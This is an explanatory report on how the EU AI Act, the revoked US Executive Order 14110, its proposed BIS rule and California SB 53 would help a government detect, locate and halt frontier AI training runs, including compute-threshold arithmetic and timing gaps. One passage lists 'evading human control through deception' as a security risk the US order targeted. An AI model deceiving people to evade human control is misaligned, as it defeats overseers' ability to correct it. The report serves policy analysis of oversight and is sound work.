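# Existing AI reporting rules and the capacity to halt frontier AI development

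## What it takes to stop AI development

Reporting rules for frontier AI are laws that require the developers of the most capable AI models, or the cloud companies that rent computers to them, to give a government information about models, training runs, safety incidents or customers. The European Union and California have such rules in force. The United States had a federal rule from 2023 until January 2025, and its Commerce Department has proposed another for cloud companies. A government that wanted to stop AI development would need much of the same information, starting with who is training a large model and on whose machines, although none of these rules was written for that purpose. How useful the rules would be to such a government depends on what a stop involves, which in turn depends on how developers make these models.

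### Training runs and computing power

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. Engineers set the weights by training the network rather than by hand. Computers feed it text, images or other data, compare its output with the right answer, adjust the weights slightly to shrink the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science for governments, divides the work into stages. Pre-training uses the most computing, occupying tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model with less computing, for example by rewarding good answers. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions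 of dollars.

The usual measure of a training run's size is its training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Regulators also use FLOP per second, which is easily confused with FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP, which measures how much calculation went into a model, from FLOP per second, which measures how fast a cluster of chips can calculate. At full speed, a cluster that runs at 10^20 FLOP per second, a figure common in regulatory proposals, would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours and 10^26 FLOP in under twelve days.

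Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks computing in AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). An Nvidia H100, the chip analysts use as a common unit, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at its peak. At that rate, one H100 would need about 16,000 years to finish the run, and 100,000 of them would need about two months. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely run at their peak. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers put them close together and connect them with fast links.

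Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first. Amazon owns the site and Anthropic uses it. In November 2026 its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego's average of about 800. A site that large is hard to hide, and Epoch finds such sites using satellite images, building permits and other records.

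But a training run is harder to see than a data centre. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is over the EU's reporting threshold. A developer could therefore repeat that run at the original pace using only about a seventieth of one building, while the rest of the building did other work.

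Outsiders also struggle to tell how much compute a given training run used. Several leading developers publish too little for anyone to calculate it, so Epoch AI estimates it from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. By mid-2025, Epoch had found 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently place below that level. Only two of the 33 had an estimate above 10^26 FLOP, the higher threshold in the American rules.

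Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and training compute is a stand-in for that. Al Ramiah and colleagues defend its use, arguing that a regulator can measure compute and act on it before a dangerous model exists, whereas tests of dangerous abilities miss the dangers that nobody thought to test for. But the compute needed for a given level of ability falls as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the low end, an equally capable version of a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in about two years.

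### Training a model and running it

Running a finished model is called inference. When a user asks a chatbot a question, chips pass the question through the model's fixed weights to produce an answer. Barnett says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 graphics chips, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. The weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, take up around one terabyte, about as much as a good laptop holds.

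Serving AI models to the public takes many chips. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and about half for inference, serving around a billion users. Much of the hardware can do either job, so a busy data centre is not evidence of a training run.

An AI model is easier for a government to stop before or during training, when it has to deal with one developer and a few very large sites, than afterwards, when it has to deal with every machine that could hold a copy. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Even a run that stops halfway leaves weights behind, since developers save intermediate copies as they go. The regime Barnett describes would therefore ban training above a threshold and let existing models keep running, so long as none of them is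 catastrophically dangerous.

The distinction between training a model and using it may become less sharp. Bengio and colleagues describe so-called reasoning systems, which do better on hard problems by computing for longer before they answer. This shifts some of the computation from training to use.

### Halt and off switch

The terms "halt" and "off switch", as used here, come from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines a halt as a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI systems until researchers have justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophe. Barnett and Scher think that could take decades. An off switch is the "technical, legal, and institutional infrastructure" that would make a halt possible on demand.

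Barnett and Scher make no secret of wanting the halt. They think the present course has a high likelihood of ending in catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Their case for the off switch does not need that premise, though. They ask governments to keep the option open, and argue that the same monitoring and enforcement would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Malo Bourgon, also of MIRI, put it to a Canadian parliamentary committee this way, in testimony on openparliament.ca: "Building an off-switch doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development." ("Branding is hard," he had just admitted.)

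Having the capacity to stop AI development is separate from deciding to use it. A government can hold a power for decades and never use it, or decide on a stop and then have to improvise the means. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order was an export-control measure whose legal basis the government did not state, and it interrupted the use of two models, not the training of any. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, dislikes the image of a kill switch partly because of cases like this. The image leads people to picture a device, but they lack a settled answer on who may stop what, and on what evidence.

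A body able to shut down AI projects around the world could abuse that power. Barnett and Scher concede some risk of authoritarian misuse, which they hope careful design and multilateral enforcement would reduce. They leave open whether the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states would have this power. They also raise a US-only version as a possible minimum, so the capacity would not have to be global from the start. Each of the four reporting rules is a law or proposed law of a single country, union or state, so from here on, "halt" also includes a stop that a single government orders on its own territory.

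### Five functions

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that could contribute to a halt, in six groups ranging from tracking chips to restricting research on better algorithms. One measure is mandatory reporting of what models can do. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include a member of the campaign group PauseAI, start from three tasks: governance sets the rules, enforcement secures compliance, and verification checks whether compliance occurred. They compare these to tax, where a code defines taxable income, employers withhold payroll tax, and auditors later check the books.

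Neither scheme quite suits the measuring of a reporting rule. The MIRI list is a catalogue of tools, and the three-part scheme spreads the tracing of chips and customers across enforcement and verification, when tracing is the very thing a reporting rule might help with. The yardstick for the four rules is a distillation of both works, cut down to what a government needs in order to stop one training run:

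- Detection: knowing that a run is under way, or that someone plans one.
- Location: knowing whose chips the run uses and where they are.
- Authority: having the legal power to order a stop.
- Enforcement: making the order effective, if need be against the developer's will.
- Verification: showing others that the stop holds.

Stopping capacity, in these terms, is how far a government could bring a given run to an end today.

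The yardstick lists location separately because authorities cannot inspect or shut down hardware they cannot find, a point Barnett and colleagues make at the start of their catalogue. Verification has to satisfy more parties than in the tax comparison. A tax auditor reports to the government that levied the tax, but a halt across several countries must also satisfy rival states. Barnett expects states to accept prolonged restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are holding back too. The yardstick omits control of chip factories, protection of model weights against theft and limits on research. All three are in the MIRI catalogue, and a halt of many years would probably need some of them.

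One function cannot substitute for another. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that people ignore rules that nobody enforces, and get round enforcement that nobody verifies. Even before enforcement begins, a government can detect a run but be unable to locate it. Suppose Anthropic notifies a government that next month it will begin a run above 10^26 FLOP. Officials now know the developer and the rough size of the run, but not where it will take place. Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI notes, and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of six large data centres with three different owners, and the run could be in any of them, or somewhere that Epoch does not track.

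The officials could ask Anthropic where the run is taking place. If Anthropic is the company they mean to stop, they would also want the answer from someone else, most obviously the building's owner. Even with the address, they might have no law that lets them order anything. If they did have the right to cut the power, doing so at Colossus 2, one of the six sites, would also stop the work of the two other companies that use it.

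### The four rules

Two of the four rules are in force, one is no longer in force, and one was proposed but never adopted. The EU's AI Act puts its duty on providers, the parties that develop a model and place it on the European market. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, covered "dual-use foundation models", its term for powerful models that could pose serious risks to security. The US cloud proposal would require cloud companies to have customer identification programmes, which are procedures for checking and recording who their customers are, much as banks do.

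California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the first state statute to target the safety and transparency of frontier AI specifically, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Most of its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, and violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each (the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also write detailed safety frameworks. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex.

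| Rule | Who must report | What triggers the duty | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification duty | Providers of general-purpose AI models | A model that meets, or will meet, the test for systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) | European Commission | In force; the duty has applied since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Developers of dual-use foundation models; owners of very large computing clusters | A model above 10^26 FLOP; a cluster capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second | US Department of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
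| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with further duties for those above $500 million in annual revenue | A critical safety incident; for the larger developers, also their assessments of catastrophic risk | California Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| US cloud customer identification | US cloud providers | A foreign customer who opens an account (identity check) or trains a large AI model (report) | US Department of Commerce | Proposal of January 2024; not in force |

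## Advance notice of large models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Much of it regulates particular uses of AI, but its chapter on general-purpose models requires companies to tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, about their largest models. Article 51 defines which models are covered, and Article 52 sets out when and how companies must report them. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, receives the reports. A company may have to report a model before it has finished training it. Of the rules now in force, this one comes closest to requiring advance notice of a training run.

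### Which models a company must report

Article 51 defines the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

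The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how the Commission interprets these articles. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

Only general-purpose models fall under the presumption. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. In the Commission's examples, a model that only plays chess or only forecasts the weather is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

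The duty also applies only if the provider places the model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A training run in Texas is therefore covered if Europeans will be able to use the model. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly, to include online access, downloads and some internal uses, such as running processes essential to a service for other people. A developer that trains a model purely for research, or purely for customers outside the EU, does not have to give notice. This is a serious gap for a government that wants to know about every large run, because the run uses the same compute whatever the model is for, and a company's plans for the model can change after training.

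### The two-week deadline

The European Commission's *Article 52* text, as consolidated in July 2026, requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The two weeks can start when the model crosses 10^25 FLOP or when the provider learns that it will.

A recital to the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, notes that training takes considerable planning and that companies allocate computing resources up front. Providers can therefore tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. On this basis, the Commission's guidelines say that providers should estimate the total compute before starting the large pre-training run, and notify within two weeks if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. If it is below, they should keep tracking their actual and expected use during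 and after training, and notify if the total turns out to reach the threshold.

The large pre-training run also matters because the Commission dates a model's "lifecycle" from the first day of that run. Developers compress models, merge them and train them further, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, so the Commission treats everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run as a single model. Small experimental runs beforehand do not start the lifecycle, and fine-tuning afterwards does not start a new one. The provider's duty to assess and reduce risks therefore applies during the run, months before there is a product.

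Treating all later work as part of the same model makes further large training runs harder to detect. Suppose a provider notifies the Commission of a model, releases it, and a year later uses another 10^26 FLOP to improve it. On the Commission's reading, the provider does not seem to owe a new notice because the model had already met the threshold, even though the second round of training is ten times the size that triggered the first notice. But if another company modifies the model using more than a third of the original's compute, the guidelines treat that company as a provider with its own duty to notify.

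### Estimating compute before training starts

A provider may estimate training compute by any method it believes is accurate to within 30%. The guidelines describe two methods, and both can be used before a training run begins.

One works from the design of the model. For a common type of language model, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the weights and similar adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (the short pieces of text it trains on). The 6 comes from counting arithmetic. To process one token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

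Take a planned model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is a fifth above the threshold, so the company must notify the Commission. Its engineers choose both numbers before training, so they could do this calculation in advance. With a 30% margin of error, the true figure could be between 0.84 and 1.56 × 10^25. A company whose honest estimate was 0.9 × 10^25 could finish at 1.17 × 10^25 without having notified the Commission at the outset, which is why the Commission wants providers to keep measuring.

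The other method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed that the chips achieve on average. The guidelines give the example of a small language model that needed 370,000 H100 chip-hours. If each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and achieves half of that on average, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

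The provider also has to decide which compute to include. As a general rule, the Commission counts whatever contributes to the model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the compute that went into a "parent" model used for distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

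The distillation rule could allow a very large training run to go unreported. A company could use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent model, keep it in-house, and sell only a small model distilled from it. The small model might stay below the threshold, since the parent's training compute does not count towards its total. The company would have to report the parent only if its internal use amounted to placing it on the market, and the guidelines do not make clear that distillation would. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how regulation might cover the running of models as well as their training, also describes the Act's carve-outs for internal deployment as a complication. It lists four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to get frontier capabilities without crossing a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components from other models, expand an existing model,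 or use more compute when the model answers questions. The Commission has partly addressed the reuse of components by requiring providers to include the compute used to produce any existing weights they build on. Compute used when the model answers questions does not count towards the threshold at all.

### How early the notice comes

The hardware formula also shows why it matters which event starts the clock. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation:

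100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At this rate the cluster passes 10^25 FLOP after 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. If the two-week deadline ran only from that point, it would expire on about the seventeenth day, when the cluster would have done 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The implications for a government depend on the size of the run.

| Total size of the run | Length on this cluster | Progress when a deadline counted from the crossing expires |
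|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 11 days | Finished six days earlier |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 58% complete |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145 days | 12% complete |

The smallest of these runs matches Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-4o, and the largest matches its estimate for Grok 4. Of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch's mid-2025 list of models above the threshold, 22 are small enough that this cluster could have finished training them before the deadline. For models of that size, a duty to notify triggered only by crossing the threshold would just produce a record of completed runs. It would work better for the very largest models, which take longer to train. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to lengthen to about nine months by around 2027 and sees economic reasons not to extend them further. A two-week delay in notification would be tolerable for a nine-month run.

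For any smaller training run, advance notice depends on the words "will be met". Because of them, the two-week period starts as soon as the provider knows that the run will reach the threshold, and on the Commission's reading a provider should know this before the run begins. This still does not guarantee notice before the first day of training. A company that completed its estimate the evening before the run and then took the full two weeks would notify on about the thirteenth day, with some 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP already done. It would have trouble arguing that it had acted "without delay" and explaining how it had reserved 100,000 chips without an earlier estimate of how much computation the run would need. But the Act does not require a company to wait for the Commission, or even for an acknowledgement, before it starts training.

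The duty to notify began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission asked providers that were training a qualifying model on that day, or only planning one, to notify it within two weeks if they meant to place the model on the EU market. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply with the chapter. For the first year, the Commission could not punish providers that failed to notify it, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

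### Rebuttal and designation

Article 52 allows a provider to contest the classification by sending, with its notice, arguments that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the European Commission wants evidence about capabilities, such as actual or forecast test results. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters and training data. It will not accept the argument that safety measures have made a dangerous model harmless, because in its view the risk still exists and needs managing.

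The Act defines "high-impact" relative to the most advanced models of the day, so the standard rises as models improve. A model slightly above 10^25 FLOP was at the frontier in 2023. The largest known run is now about fifty times the threshold, so the provider of that same model would have a much stronger case that it is not high-impact. The Commission says it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, which lets it exempt smaller models one at a time without changing the threshold in the law. The provider's obligations continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the provider's case, the obligations end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

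The outcome of the objection matters little for detection, because the Commission already knows about the model by the time a company objects. A company that objects will also usually have told the Commission more about its model than one that does not.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of experts, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the leading models. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a protein model. ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold, but the paper argues that it qualifies partly because of its unusual inputs and outputs.

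The power to designate helps against models that are dangerous for their size, which a compute threshold misses, but it does not give anyone advance notice of a training run, because the Commission has to know about a model before it can designate it. In the Commission's view, developers do not have to notify it of a model below 10^25 FLOP, however capable they expect the model to be, except for the heavily modified models described above. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notice, and can fine the provider, but somebody else has to bring the model to its attention.

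### What the Code of Practice adds

In 2025, independent experts drew up a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission and the member states accept as a way for providers to show they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, each company that signs agrees to write a framework describing how it identifies and handles systemic risks and the risk tiers it uses to judge its models. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), signatories must confirm the framework at least two weeks before they place a model on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

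In the framework, signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their existing models has reached. For example, a company whose most capable model is in the second of four tiers for help with cyberattacks would have to tell the AI Office when it expects to have a model in the third.

A forecast of this kind can reach further ahead than a notice under Article 52, because it can concern a model whose training nobody has planned yet. It also covers what the next models will be able to do, which a government would presumably care about in deciding on a halt. But it is a weak means of finding a training run. The forecast concerns a level of risk and need not identify any particular run, and a company that intends to train a much larger model without leaving its current tier has nothing to forecast. Each company also defines its own tiers,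 so the AI Office cannot tell which company will be first simply by comparing their dates.

The AI Office may learn more through informal cooperation with companies, though the companies decide how much to share. The Office encourages this cooperation while models are in training, and companies that do not sign the Code should expect closer scrutiny and have to explain how they comply by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

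### The number of models and the dispute over the threshold

Epoch AI's count of 33 models above the threshold dates from mid-2025. It covers publicly disclosed models worldwide, including Chinese and Saudi ones that may never reach the EU market, so it does not equal the number of notices the Commission should have received. Many of Epoch AI's estimates are also less precise than an official figure from the developer would be. It rates only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision and ten as speculative. For eight of those ten, it gives no number and infers from the model's performance and the developer's resources that the training run must have been large enough. If providers comply, the Commission has a figure for each model that is accurate to within 30%.

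The total has certainly risen since. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. By Epoch AI's estimate, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a fixed threshold covers more of the industry every year.

Governments and experts have pressed the Commission to change the threshold. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher one to lighten the burden on their own companies. France's interest is clear from Epoch's list, which includes two models from the Paris company Mistral, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But people with no such interest also supported a revision, among them Yoshua Bengio,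 the lead author of the *International AI Safety Report*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically after that. The Commission can change the threshold itself by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, but the Act contains no formula for when or by how much.

So far the Commission has studied whether to update the threshold. Its science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published six expert reports on classifying models, one of them about compute thresholds. In February 2026 the threshold review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which drew on press reports of an internal note. Work on the criteria for systemic risk had become a lower priority. Two months later,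 Bertuzzi found that the Commission still had not committed to an update. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a summary for companies, describes the threshold as "currently under review". In September 2026 *Beyond Training* still listed 10^25 FLOP as the threshold in force.

Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would at first weaken a government's ability to stop frontier training less than it might seem. Most of the models on Epoch's mid-2025 list would have dropped out, but the higher threshold would still catch the largest runs, which would concern such a government most. The AI Office would have fewer files to read, though only briefly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment, and more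 than 200 by 2030. On the central projection, the higher threshold would soon cover about as many models as the lower one did in mid-2025. Runs between the two thresholds, such as one of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would no longer need a notice, even though better methods may later give a run of that size the abilities of today's largest models.

### What the notice leaves out

A notice has to demonstrate that the model meets the condition. The European Commission says that it should, in particular, give the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at the estimate, including any approximations.

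For the model in the first calculation above, the company could write "1.2 × 10^25 FLOP" and explain that it multiplied six by 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. An official would learn from this that the company was training or planning a large model, but not where the chips were. The guidelines do not ask for the data centre's address, the cluster's owner, or the run's start and end dates.

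A company that used the hardware method would reveal somewhat more, since its explanation would have to include the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. That would narrow the search to sites with enough chips of the right kind. But providers can choose the method, and those that prefer not to discuss their hardware can estimate training compute from parameters and tokens instead.

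After the notice, Article 52 does not require a provider to report that a run has begun, is half finished, or has moved to another site. According to the European Commission, providers must keep technical documentation on the training process, computing resources and energy consumption of their models, and give it to the AI Office on request. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had formal powers to demand information and to fine companies that break the rules.

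The Commission also has no independent way to measure compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the existing threshold rules rely on companies' self-reported compute figures. A company that understated its estimate by half might go unnoticed for a long time, because outsiders can estimate compute only roughly.

Other governments and the public do not see the notices. Providers submit them through EU SEND, which keeps the information confidential, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Article 52 does require the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The article sets no deadline for publishing the first list or adding a model to it, and it does not require the list to include a model's training compute or whether the model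 is still in training.

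## Training-run and cluster reports under the revoked US order

For just under fifteen months, the United States had a reporting duty that covered the location of chips, which a notice under Article 52 need not include. President Biden created the duty in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report on their most powerful models and their largest computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished turning section 4.2 into a regulation.

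### What section 4.2 required

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports. Any company developing a dual-use foundation model, or showing an intent to develop one, had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that training from intruders. It also had to state who owned and held the model's weights, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do.

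The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. This applied whether or not they trained models themselves.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model mainly by what it could do. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, work across many contexts, and perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards still met the definition, much as the European Commission does not count safety measures in a rebuttal.

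Because a developer cannot test a model before training it, the order told the Secretary to set technical thresholds for reporting. Until the Secretary did so, reporting applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

For most models, the US threshold was ten times the EU's, so the US duty covered fewer of them. But it applied whether or not the developer meant to sell the model, so it included the research-only runs that the EU's duty does not cover.

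### From a survey to a quarterly rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that also administers export controls, handled the reporting. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported the start of the scheme three days later. By September, major AI developers and computing providers had sent in their first answers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

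A survey like this covers only one moment and only the companies that officials have already thought to ask. The rule BIS proposed in September 2024 would have required companies to report without being asked. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought it might be the most significant American AI regulation so far, although it required little more of developers than an email or two every few months. Bullock (2024) argued in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that the government would need practice deciding what to ask and interpreting the answers before it could regulate frontier models more ambitiously.

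The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), set four filing dates a year: 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. On each date, a company above the thresholds would email BIS a list of its "applicable activities", meaning large training runs and the building or buying of large clusters, including any planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one.

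A company that had reported once would have had to keep writing to BIS for the next seven quarters, even if only to affirm that it had nothing to report. This would have helped with detection, because a known developer that started another run in secret would have had to send the government a false statement rather than just stay silent.

BIS's questions had to cover the topics in section 4.2, such as the security of the weights and the results of safety tests, but BIS could also ask about anything else it considered relevant to safety or national security. The rule therefore allowed BIS, but did not require it, to ask when a run would start, which cluster it would use and where the company would keep intermediate copies of the weights. A government would want all three answers before ordering a stop.

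The duty would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation formed under American law, including its foreign branches. A company training a model abroad would therefore have had to report it only if the company was American.

BIS also adjusted the order's thresholds.

| | Order's interim thresholds, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
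| Model | More than 10^26 operations to train the model | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Biological model | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second at its theoretical peak | More than 10^20 operations per second at its theoretical peak, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
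| Cluster site | A single data centre | No such condition |

"Without sparsity" rules out the higher speeds that chip makers quote for calculations that skip zeros. The threshold equals around 100,000 H100 chips at their ordinary peak speed. BIS dropped the single-site condition, so neighbouring buildings that work as one cluster could count, but its faster network requirement excluded some clusters that the order had covered.

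The order's threshold applied to all the computation used to train a model, whereas the proposed rule applied to each training run. BIS defined a run as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning. A company would therefore have had to report a second round of training above 10^26 operations separately, which does not seem to be the case in the EU. But a company might have split its training into two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations and argued that neither was reportable, although the finished model took 1.2 × 10^26.

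Few companies would have had to file at first. BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds, a surprisingly wide range given that it had surveyed the industry more than seven months earlier. It noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model threshold. It expected reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, which would be about 330 hours each if there were 15, or two months' work for one employee.

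### A 29-day run on a quarterly calendar

A cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP per second, only just large enough to approach the reporting threshold, is as fast as the 100,000-chip cluster in the EU example. At the same 40% utilisation, it reaches the model threshold in

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

A quarter lasts about 91 days, so this cluster could complete three such runs in a row between two filing dates. A run that started on 16 April would end in mid-May. If companies had to report only what they had already done, BIS would learn of that run on 15 July, two months too late to stop it.

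Under the forward-looking part of the duty, however, the company would have to include the run in its 15 April notice, along with everything else it planned up to 15 October. Notices would be due every three months and each would cover the next six, so a company that plans early would first report a run between three and six months before it starts. For a run due to begin on 1 August, the January notice would be too early, since it would cover only the period to 15 July. The April notice would include the run and give the government three and a half months' warning.

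The filing schedule does not give advance notice of a run that a company plans between filing dates. Suppose a company decides on 20 April to begin a 29-day run on 1 May. The run ends on 30 May, but the company can wait until 15 July to report it because the rule does not require updates between filing dates. Few companies could rent 100,000 chips at ten days' notice, but one already using that many for other work could reassign them. A company might also plan a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP in good faith, then continue past the threshold because it liked the early results.

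The EU's two-week deadline has no such gap because it does not depend on fixed filing dates. But an EU notice may arrive only around the start of a training run, while the US rule would have required companies to report their plans months earlier.

BIS would also have needed time to get the details. If it had sent questions the day it received an April notice, the company's answers would have been due on 15 May, about when the run that started on 16 April would have finished. Officials would have known from the notice that a run was coming, but they might not have learned much about it while it was under way. For the August run, they would have had time to ask questions, get answers and follow up.

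According to Bullock, Anthropic asked BIS to collect reports twice a year instead of four times. Anthropic did not object to mandatory reporting itself, but the change would have removed most of the guaranteed warning for a government that wanted to stop a run. If reports were due in January and July and still covered the next six months, a company planning a run for 1 August would first report it on 15 July, about two weeks ahead.

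### Cluster reports and the location of a run

The cluster reports would have given the government a second source of information about training runs. Most frontier developers rent their hardware, so one company would often report the run and another the cluster. If the order were still in force, Anthropic would tell BIS that it planned a run above 10^26 FLOP, and Amazon would tell BIS that it had a very large cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana. Neither report alone would prove that the run was in New Carlisle. But few sites are large enough for a run of that size, and BIS could ask both companies where the run was and compare their answers.

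A list of clusters also helps to find unreported runs, because a run that size needs a large cluster. Officials could start with a short list of buildings and their owners instead of searching the whole country. The list would also have included some unfinished clusters, since owners had to report those they planned to build or acquire within six months.

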